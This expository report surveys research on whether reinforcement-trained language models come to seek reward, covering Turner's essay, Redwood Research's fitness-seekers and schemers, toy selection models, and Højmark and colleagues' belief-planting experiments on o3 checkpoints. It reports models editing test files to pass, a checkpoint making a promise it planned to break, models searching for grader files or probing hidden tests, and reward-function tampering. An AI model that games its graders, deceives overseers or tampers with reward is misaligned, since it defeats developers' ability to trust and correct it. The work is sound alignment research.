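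In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent that fully understands its situation does strictly better if it values only success than if it also has a taste for eating. Sorg and colleagues likewise expect substitute goals to become less useful as an agent's limits disappear. An AI model that understands its grader well needs substitute goals less than an early human did, so part of the explanation for human drives does not apply to it.

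But this removes an obstacle to pursuing reward without providing a reason to pursue it. Reinforcement strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, which could be a habit of considering what the grader wants or an existing disposition to answer questions correctly. A model can also know what reward is without knowing what a particular grader will reward. In some tasks this is easy to guess, but in others just doing the task is simpler than guessing.

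Soares can point out that people now understand fitness and still do not pursue it. But people acquired the concept only two or three generations ago, after their drives had formed, so they are a poor test of what selection would do to a species that had the concept from the start. Language models have the concept of reward before they receive any rewards.

### One case and its limits

Human evolution does show that a process that selects for one thing can produce capable agents that pursue other things, and that continue to do so after they understand what the process selected for. The lamp planner already showed that such an agent could exist, but an engineer built it to be one, whereas evolution produced humans through a search that nobody designed.

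We can learn much less from human evolution about how often such mismatches occur. Suppose we start by treating every frequency from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Observing one mismatch raises the expected frequency from one half to two thirds, but still leaves a 25% probability that fewer than half of all such processes produce one. Even this modest conclusion assumes that training and evolution are random draws from the same population, which the critics deny. Other species add few independent cases because they share the genetic channel, the sparse feedback and much of their ancestry with humans.

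Engineers can study this more easily than biologists can, because they can train many networks, vary the reward and what each network has learned beforehand, and count how often each kind of goal appears.

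## What selection for high reward implies about motives

Training selects for reward, since algorithms such as REINFORCE make actions that earned more reward more likely. Some people conclude that a policy trained for long enough will want reward, so there is no need to count goals in trained networks. But that conclusion also requires that wanting reward is the only way to earn the most of it, or at least the way that training will find. The corridor's lamp planner earned the maximum without representing reward at all, so this assumption needs its own support.

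### Reward as an update

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes this inference. It defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. This report uses "value reward" in a similar sense, and neither definition requires the agent to represent reward explicitly.

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which describes what reward does during training. In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is probably processing trash, cans and arm movements, so each press strengthens its tendencies to notice trash and put it away. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates, but this gives it no reason to press the button, because doing so would turn it into a robot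 that presses buttons, and less trash would get put away.

An agent could still come to value reward. If it already chooses some actions because it expects them to be rewarding, and those actions earn reward, training can strengthen that way of choosing. Turner expected this to produce at most weak, secondary desires for reward, because other motives would form first.

He answers the selection argument directly by arguing that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal. He also cites evolution as a counterexample.

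Proofs that an algorithm converges to an optimal policy don't establish that training for high reward produces an agent motivated by reward, because they assume a complete model of the environment or unlimited exploration. Under those assumptions, an agent would end up crossing the world for a drug that gave enough reward. But an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself, so a trained agent may never find out what a reward button does.

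The essay originally claimed that policy-gradient methods reinforce the computations that led to the reward, but Turner withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022. A gradient update changes whichever weights would make the rewarded action more likely, including some that contributed little when the agent took it. The robot's processing when the person pressed the button is therefore only a rough guide to what training strengthens.

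### Policies that search for reward

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which train a policy without using a model of the environment to plan. Some systems outside this group do optimise reward explicitly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches ahead for moves with a high estimated chance of winning. In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates several answers, a second model trained to predict reward scores them, and a program returns the answer with the highest score.

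Engineers built the search into both systems, much as they did with the corridor's reward planner. Like that planner, AlphaZero needn't value the reward signal. Its model of the world contains only positions in the game, so its search can't include falsifying the record of who won.

Model-free training can also produce a policy that tracks reward, as it did with the meta-trained bandit networks. So we can't infer that a policy doesn't pursue reward just because its training algorithm does no planning. But the bandit networks may use reward only as evidence, like the agent that wanted tokens.

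### How pretraining changed Turner's view

Turner still maintains that reward is not an agent's goal by definition, that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals, and that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimise their reward signal. Language models often game their tests, but he doesn't count this as evidence against the last claim. A model that writes the expected outputs into its code instead of solving the problem has found an unintended way to score well, but it doesn't necessarily value the score. Models have rarely tampered with the signal itself. An Anthropic experiment gradually nudged a model towards rewriting its reward function, and the model did so in only a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials.

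He has, however, withdrawn one of his arguments, that reward could become an agent's main goal only early in training, when the agent would not yet know what reward was. Language models already know the concept, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He also considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022 for two other reasons. Models may have learned from their training text that clever AIs chase reward, and then act accordingly. And it now seems easy to him to make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

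Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a system into a reward optimiser without deliberate help. He would be wrong only if a system chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings, without instructions or demonstrations to do so, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

A model that inferred what its grader favored and wrote exactly that, but left the scoring software alone, would not meet these demanding criteria, though it would still be reward-seeking in the sense used here. Højmark and colleagues' finding that a tendency to side with the grader rises during training is therefore compatible with Turner's prediction.

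A model's written reasoning may not settle whether it values reward. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating how AIs reason in its training text.

### Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges

Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in 2025 to predict which motives training will favour. It treats a trained model as containing cognitive patterns, computations that influence its actions. When a pattern's actions earn reward, the reward strengthens the pattern, giving it more influence on the model after release. That influence has further consequences, such as long-term power. A pattern is fit if its actions lead to it influencing the released model.

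A follow-up, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, describes three families of motives that can all be maximally fit. Each aims at a different part of this causal chain. For example, if some coding problems in training have faulty tests that accept only a wrong answer, models with any of these motives would learn to give that answer, but for different reasons.

| Family | What it ultimately wants | Why it gives the wrong answer | If it learns that the grader now wants the right answer |
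|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Influence in the released model, or a close cause of it, such as reward | The answer earns reward | Gives the right answer |
| Schemer | Something that influence would bring, such as long-term power | Reward helps it to reach release | Gives the right answer while that serves its plan |
| Kludge | Several narrower things that happen to earn reward together | It has a drive to make tests pass | May keep giving the wrong answer |

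A schemer and a fitness-seeker that pursues reward are both reward-seeking, but only the fitness-seeker values reward for its own sake. The kludge need not represent reward at all. If all three earn the maximum reward in training, their rewards can't explain why training produced one rather than another.

Reward is also only one thing a fitness-seeker might want. It could want a high reward for the whole episode, a high return for its current action, or influence in the released model by any means. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action's return then equals that reward, so the first two aims lead to the same behaviour.

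Models with different motives can behave differently in what Redwood Research calls an honest test. Developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated environment, and the model knows that they may not release it if it misbehaves. A model that wants only reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, while a schemer or a model that wants influence should decline. Developers who trained away every model that took the offer might therefore be left with models that are harder to detect. The test depends on the model believing the offer.

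### What decides between equally rewarded motives

Simplicity may help determine which motives training produces. A fitness-seeker and a schemer each apply a single goal everywhere, so training can strengthen that goal in every task, whereas it strengthens each part of a kludge of motives only where that part is useful. A schemer also needs to reason about why it is seeking reward and when to stop. If it never needs to stop during training, this reasoning may fade, leaving a fitness-seeker. Redwood Research thinks fitness-seekers are far from certain to emerge, partly because developers can change the training so that well-intentioned motives also lead to nearly the maximum reward.

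Another factor is how common each motive is at the start. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed a model that acts on one of several fixed patterns at a time. Pattern i has probability w_i, and training adjusts the numbers behind these probabilities by following the gradient of average reward. If patterns i and j both earn the highest reward r*, and the average reward is R̄, then

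$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar R).$$

The right-hand side is positive if i is more common than j and the model still fails sometimes. The gap between the two patterns therefore widens, even though both earn the same reward.

A model might start with a 20% chance of acting from a wish to do the task, a 10% chance of acting from a wish for reward, and a 70% chance of acting on a pattern that fails. Both wishes earn a reward of 1, and the failing pattern earns 0. Once training has raised the model's success rate to 99%, the wish to do the task has a probability of about 92.5% and the wish for reward about 6.5%, so the ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to about 14:1. If the two wishes had swapped starting probabilities, their final probabilities would be swapped too.

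Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses similar equations to show that models with different motives can look identical throughout training and then behave differently in new situations. Chance also affects the outcome, because real training uses a limited sample of answers. In Geodesic's simulations, the final split between two equally rewarded actions that started out equally likely varied widely between runs, depending on which action the model happened to sample early.

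A motive that is common at the start of training is less likely to last if a rarer one earns more reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts at a task earn an average reward of 0.8, because the model can solve only 80% of the problems, while cheating always earns 1. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model first learns to make honest attempts, but with enough further training it learns to cheat.

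The details depend on the equations. In the standard model of natural selection, two equally fit types keep the same ratio, so a 2:1 advantage would stay 2:1. Geodesic does not present its results as proof that language models behave this way.

Barzdukas and colleagues showed that training can select between dispositions in a small language model. They first trained it on 1,500 transcripts to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", with about equal probability. Alice answered correctly when the prompt began with "Distribution: A" and refused when it began with "Distribution: B". Bob did the reverse. The questions were the same in both cases.

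The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A prompts only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A prompts and fell from 40% to 0% on B prompts. It had not lost the ability to answer the questions, since training on B prompts instead made it answer as Bob. But the researchers had planted both dispositions, so the experiment provides little evidence about which motives an ordinary model starts with.

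### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, an essay on when training favours reward-seeking, adds the possibility that a model gets better at each way of thinking as it practises. It sorts a model's answers into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If p is the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, and s_r and s_l are the average rewards with and without it, the expected reward is

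$$R = p\,s_r + (1-p)\,s_l.$$

Training adjusts the log-odds of p, written x = ln(p/(1 − p)). Since the derivative of p with respect to x is p(1 − p), the gradient is

$$\frac{dR}{dx} = p(1-p)(s_r - s_l).$$

With p = 0.01, s_r = 0.6 and s_l = 0.4, the gradient is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002. Reward-seeking gets 50% more reward than ordinary reasoning, but the model does it so rarely that training barely strengthens it. At p = 0.5, the same difference in reward would give a gradient of 0.05, about 25 times as large.

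If both kinds of reasoning earn full reward, the gradient is zero and p stays the same, whether it is 1% or 99%. A policy can therefore be optimal with any amount of reward-seeking. In the earlier example, the more common motive kept gaining probability only because there was a separate failing pattern to displace. Here, s_r and s_l already include any failures.

Training also improves ordinary reasoning, which gets most of the practice. If the log-odds of s_l is adjustable too, its gradient is (1 − p)s_l(1 − s_l), or about 0.24 at the start, which is 120 times the gradient for p. If each log-odds rises by its gradient per unit of training time and s_r stays at 0.6, ordinary reasoning catches up after about 3.3 units, when p has risen from 1% to only about 1.003%. After that, ordinary reasoning gets more reward, and training makes reward-seeking rarer.

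The result would be different if the two skills improved at different speeds, which *Physics of RL* calls their "learnabilities". Reward-seeking can win if it starts well ahead and ordinary reasoning improves slowly. It can also win without a head start if it improves much faster, for example because thinking about the grader helps a model discover better strategies.

### Training on many environments

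Diverse training might favour reward-seeking because asking what will be rewarded is useful in many tasks, whereas a trick for one kind of puzzle may be useless elsewhere. In the extreme case, an increase in reward-seeking in one environment carries over fully to all the others, while improvements in ordinary reasoning don't carry over. With n environments, the gradient on the log-odds of p is then n times as large.

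Using the same numbers as before, 100 environments would raise p to only about 1.5% by the time ordinary reasoning caught up. With 1,000 environments, p would pass 50% after about 0.6 units of training time, long before ordinary reasoning caught up. The threshold between these outcomes is roughly 300 environments, or roughly 3,000 if p started at 0.1% instead of 1%. Fewer would be enough if the reward-seeking reasoning also improved with practice.

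*Physics of RL* also calculates that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed before it takes over. The relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern persisted in simulations where environments differed and learning transferred more between similar ones. For these simulations, the paper assumed that reward-seeking initially earned more reward on average and transferred at least as well as ordinary skills.

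Other assumptions also matter. The model treats reward-seeking as either present or absent in an answer, adds up the effects of different environments, and lets either kind of reasoning eventually earn full reward. It also assumes that getting better at a task by ordinary reasoning doesn't improve reward-seeking answers to the same task. This is unrealistic, because a reward-seeking AI still has to do the mathematics to get a high score in mathematics. *Physics of RL* acknowledges this and notes that dropping the assumption could make reward-seeking easier to learn, since reward-seeking answers could then use ordinary skills. But dropping it would also remove much of the initial advantage if reward-seeking added nothing to those skills.

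The argument also applies to any reasoning that carries over between tasks, such as arithmetic or trying to do what the user asked. *Reward is not the optimization target* made a similar point in 2022. It accepted that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward more than it reinforces any task-specific habit, but noted that the same training selects equally strongly for agents that just do the rewarded activities. When reinforcement learning begins, a pretrained assistant may also try to follow the user's instructions much more often than it seeks reward.

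Reward-seeking would then need some other advantage, which flawed graders could provide. If reward-seeking earns 0.8 in all 1,000 environments, while following the user's intentions earns 0.8 in the 900 with sound graders and only 0.3 in the 100 with flawed ones, the averages are 0.80 and 0.75. This difference of 0.05 is a quarter of the toy model's, but it lasts as long as the flaws do. A kludge could remove it by combining a general habit of doing the task with an exception for each kind of flaw. It would need more exceptions if there were more kinds of flaw, whereas a reward-seeker that can work out what each grader rewards can use the same reasoning for all of them.

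## Experiments that separate earning reward from seeking it

Different motives can earn the same reward in training. To tell them apart, experimenters have to find or create a situation in which the action that earns the most reward is not the one that best accomplishes the intended task, as with the lever in the corridor.

A well-known early example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which agents earned reward for reaching a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported that agents trained with the coin at the end of the level still ran to the end when the coin was somewhere else. The experiment separated two goals, the coin and the end of the level, and neither is reward. The coin earned the agents reward, as the cheese did in the maze, but an agent could want the coin without wanting reward.

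The agents that ran past the coin missed out on reward, but this doesn't prove that they were indifferent to it. An agent that wanted reward and had learned to expect it at the end of the level would have run there too. Distinguishing the two would require telling the agent that the reward had moved, which is possible with a language model but hardly possible with a network that sees only the game's screen.

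### Planting a belief about the grader

The easiest way to give a language model information is to put it in the prompt. In one test by Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, the user asks for an odd number while a block of metadata shows a grader that rewards even ones. In a hand-picked example, the model deliberately disregarded the user to satisfy the grader.

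But a prompt like this looks like a test, and a capable model may do whatever it thinks the tester wants. The team therefore relies mainly on training to instill the belief. They have a language model write thousands of articles, memos and style guides from a fictional world in which some claim is true, then train the model under study on them. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it, because the model under study might imitate that AI.

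Planting a single belief was not enough to show whom a model was trying to please. In an early trial, the documents said that EU law required a certain coding style. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted the style because it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law. Similarly, a model trying to please users could take the grader's preference as evidence of what users prefer.

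The researchers therefore gave two parties opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and that users prefer loops. A second copy learns the reverse. Both copies then write code for the same tasks, with prompts that mention neither preference. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the first and second copies use comprehensions, the measure of siding with the grader is

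$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with users has a negative gap. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points, or about 1.4 in log-odds. Log-odds are useful when a rate is already close to 0% or 100% and can't move much further. For example, a rise from 95% to 99% is only 4 percentage points but about 1.7 in log-odds.

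The full design has four parties: the grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law as a control that should matter little. It also has three style choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. The researchers chose these styles because they are matters of taste, so a model has little reason to change its style except to suit somebody. Each preference of each party has its own set of about 4,600 documents.

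### Models with known aims

To test whether the method could identify a model's real target, Højmark and colleagues first trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In every comparison on short Python tasks, the model favoured the party it had been trained to please. When the grader and users disagreed, the gap in the grader-pleasing version's use of comprehensions was 81 percentage points.

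The method worked less well on the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. The original gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader on all four sets, and the training moved it towards users on all four. So the method detected the direction of the change, but anyone who looked only at the final gaps would have misidentified the model's target.

The researchers blame the model more than the method. When they asked each version directly whom it tried to please, the user-pleasing one named users 82% of the time, while the grader-pleasing one named the grader 99% of the time. They also acknowledge that a small amount of training on examples probably instils surface patterns rather than deep preferences, so a method that works on these models may not work on a disposition that arose during reinforcement learning.

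### Promises made by o3 checkpoints

The researchers then examined four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run meant to make OpenAI's reasoning model o3 more capable. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the results may not hold for the o3 that OpenAI released.

The team finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of the six pairs of parties, three styles and two directions. It tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these involve a moral conflict, such as whether to disable a monitor, but for this measurement the team looked only at the style of the code. On average, the gap in favour of the grader was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed much less.

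In the researchers' statistical model, the probability of an increase rounds to 1.000 for each of the grader's three opponents. But the increase varied by task. It was clear on short Python tasks, while on a set of ethical dilemmas, when the grader was opposed to users, the probability of an increase was only 17%.

Another experiment used honesty instead of style. To complete a coding task, the model needs an editing tool that requires administrator rights. A supervisor grants those rights only if the model promises never to use the tool. The model can then keep its promise and leave the task unfinished, or break it and finish. Here is how often copies of the earliest and latest checkpoints broke the promise:

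| What the documents said | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap in percentage points | 16 | 78 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.7 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task made little difference. It broke the promise much less often after learning that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. The checkpoint followed the grader whether that meant lying or giving up on the task.

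At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that this is because all the documents discuss honesty at length, which makes any model think about honesty more. Both copies received documents about honesty, so comparing them controls for this effect. In a second test, where the model is under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, the gap between the copies was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

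In one hand-picked transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then considered whether the grader would count it as one too, decided that the grader only ran tests on the code, and made the promise while planning to break it.

### Does learning to cheat make a model care about graders?

A model that cheats on tests may have learned only a few tricks. Redwood Research had trained versions of the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks that rewarded any solution the tests accepted. Both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues gave the original models and the cheating versions the same documents about coding style. The table shows the gap in the use of comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the grader's three opponents.

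| Model | Before training that rewarded cheating | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents contain nothing about editing test files, and a habit of editing them gives a model no reason to prefer one way of building a list. The change in gpt-oss-120b therefore suggests that it had learned something more general about satisfying graders. The evidence from Kimi is weaker because its increase was small and, on the promise task, some of its gaps shrank or became negative. This was partly because Kimi almost never used one of the styles on that task, which made the estimates very uncertain.

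Cheating does not always spread so readily. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written constitution whose rules included never gaming an evaluation. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments where it could cheat. To measure cheating, they used tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by disobeying them. On one set of these tasks, the same reinforcement learning raised the original model's cheating rate from 3% to 38%. The models trained on a constitution also learned to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following it in separate conversations.

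The results differed on single questions that openly state an exploitable grading rule, such as a thank-you note scored by how many times it uses phrases like "grateful". The constitution-trained models cheated on these about half as often as the original model, even after both had learned to cheat at coding. If training had given them an overriding desire for reward, they should have exploited these rules readily. However, Khursheed and colleagues did not vary what the models believed about their graders, so their results can't show whether the cheating at coding came from reward-seeking or from a habit of making tests pass.

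Another of their experiments shows why a model's written reasoning may not settle whether it is seeking reward. They rewarded models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. By the end of training, 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers followed reasoning that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. Reward had produced the behaviour, but the models' written justification was about the scope of their rules.

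### Other explanations for the o3 results

Something other than reward-seeking might explain the larger gaps at the late checkpoint. For example, the late checkpoint may be better at recalling the documents, which it did mention more often. Among the longest fifth of its reasoning traces on the ten added sets of tasks, about 11% referred to the planted preferences, compared with about 1% for the early checkpoint.

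Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on only the answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The gap in favour of the grader still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% against each opponent. But this filter left no more than 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten added sets, and none on several, so the check relies on very little data. Direct questions gave better evidence, since all four checkpoints almost always answered correctly when asked what the grader preferred.

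The late checkpoint might also have found the documents about graders more believable than the others. The researchers asked both checkpoints to rate the documents' realism from 1 to 20, and the late one gave slightly lower ratings for every party, which doesn't support this explanation. They haven't ruled out that "grader" is more closely associated with programming than "users" or "leadership" are, so that a model with more coding experience defaults to it. They suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide.

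Finetuning on the documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways. All the evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run, so it can't show how often reinforcement learning has this effect.

### When a model recognises the test

Planting beliefs through documents works only if the model accepts the information in them. The researchers used other language models to search about 80,000 answers for signs of doubt, and found one that suggested the planted information might be a red herring. A model could have doubts without writing them down. The researchers are also unsure whether the method will keep working on more capable models.

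They also tried stating the two parties' preferences in the prompt, which takes far fewer resources. The models often identified this as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had received safety training, raised the possibility that the grader's preference was a trap.

GPT-5.5's behaviour also depended on whether the prompt included a short label naming the task. With the preferences in the user's message and no label, the model sided with the grader over users by 40 percentage points and over the leadership by 19. When the researchers added the label "subtle_bug", these gaps became −5 and −9. The same model could therefore appear to seek reward or to avoid it.

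The prompt version also gave different results for o3. Both checkpoints sided with the grader, but the late one did not do so more consistently. When the preferences were in the user's message, the gap against users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while the gap against the leadership went from 50 to 48. When the preferences were elsewhere in the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

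Højmark and colleagues trust the documents over the prompts, partly because they expected reward-seeking to increase with training and the documents showed an increase. This is somewhat circular, since they were trying to find out whether it increased. Their other reasons are that the late checkpoint reasoned more about being tested and was worse at following instructions in general, which would weaken its response to anything in a prompt. But the two measurements disagree about the trend across the same checkpoints, so the case for an increase depends on which one is more reliable.

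### Two definitions of seeking reward

Højmark and colleagues call a policy reward-seeking only if it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. "Grader" here includes monitors that check a model after release. Reward-seeking in their sense comes in degrees and can vary with the setting, so a model might seek reward when writing code but not in ordinary conversation.

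Turner's definition of a "reward optimizer", by contrast, depends only on whether an agent reliably chooses reward over the task. An agent can meet either definition without meeting the other. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. If it made such choices reliably, it would fit Turner's definition, but it had no concept of a grader, so it would not be reward-seeking under the other definition.

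By contrast, a model that switches to the grader's favourite quotation marks responds to a belief about its grader, but it completes the task either way and gives up nothing for reward. The promise experiment comes closer to Turner's choice, though only in one condition. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, the model could finish the task and earn the reward by breaking its promise. When they said that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint usually kept its promise and passed up the chance to finish the task. It

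 chose approval over the task, but an honest model would also have kept its promise.

### Reward as an end or as a means

A fitness-seeker that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and a schemer that wants it only to avoid being retrained would produce the same gap, so neither the size of the gap nor its growth can show that a model values reward. Højmark and colleagues accept that their definition covers both kinds of model.

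A third model might care only about doing its job but assume that the grader's criteria define the job. The documents make this less plausible by stating that users or the leadership want something else. They don't rule it out, though, especially in programming, where the task is often to pass the tests.

An experiment to separate the first two models would have to vary what reward leads to as well as what earns it. For example, new documents could state that the grader still scores a certain kind of task, but that those scores no longer affect training or release. The model whose goal was to avoid retraining would then have no reason to please the grader on those tasks, while the model whose goal was approval would keep trying to please it. Redwood Research's honest test, in which developers offer a model control over its own reward, uses a similar idea.

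### Tampering with the reward itself

Turner's proposed test of his prediction is stricter than any of these experiments. A model must choose reward over the task without having been taught to, and must also try to influence the reward signal, for example by altering stored scores or deceiving the process that assigns them.

Even a model that met these conditions might only be imitating text about misaligned AI from its training data. Turner therefore adds a second prediction, which would require further evidence. Researchers could provide this evidence by repeating the result with a model trained on no text about AI, by removing the stereotype of the badly behaved AI from the model and finding that the behaviour persisted, or by showing through analysis that reinforcement learning alone had produced it.

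Turner cites the experiment in Anthropic's 2024 paper *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which the company nudged a model towards rewriting its reward function. The model rewrote it in fewer than 1 in 500 trials. Those cases would not satisfy Turner's test, because the training was designed to encourage them.

The low rate is good evidence that this model didn't reliably take control of its reward when it could. It is weaker evidence that the model had no interest in reward, because a model that wanted a high score might have missed the opportunity or expected to be caught.

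More recent models do look for information about how they are scored. On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints searched for the grader's files in roughly a quarter to a third of the runs where they had the tools to do so, and the late checkpoint did so more often than the early one. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. Reading a grader's files does not itself change the score, and it would help both a model that seeks reward and one that seeks only to learn what the task requires.
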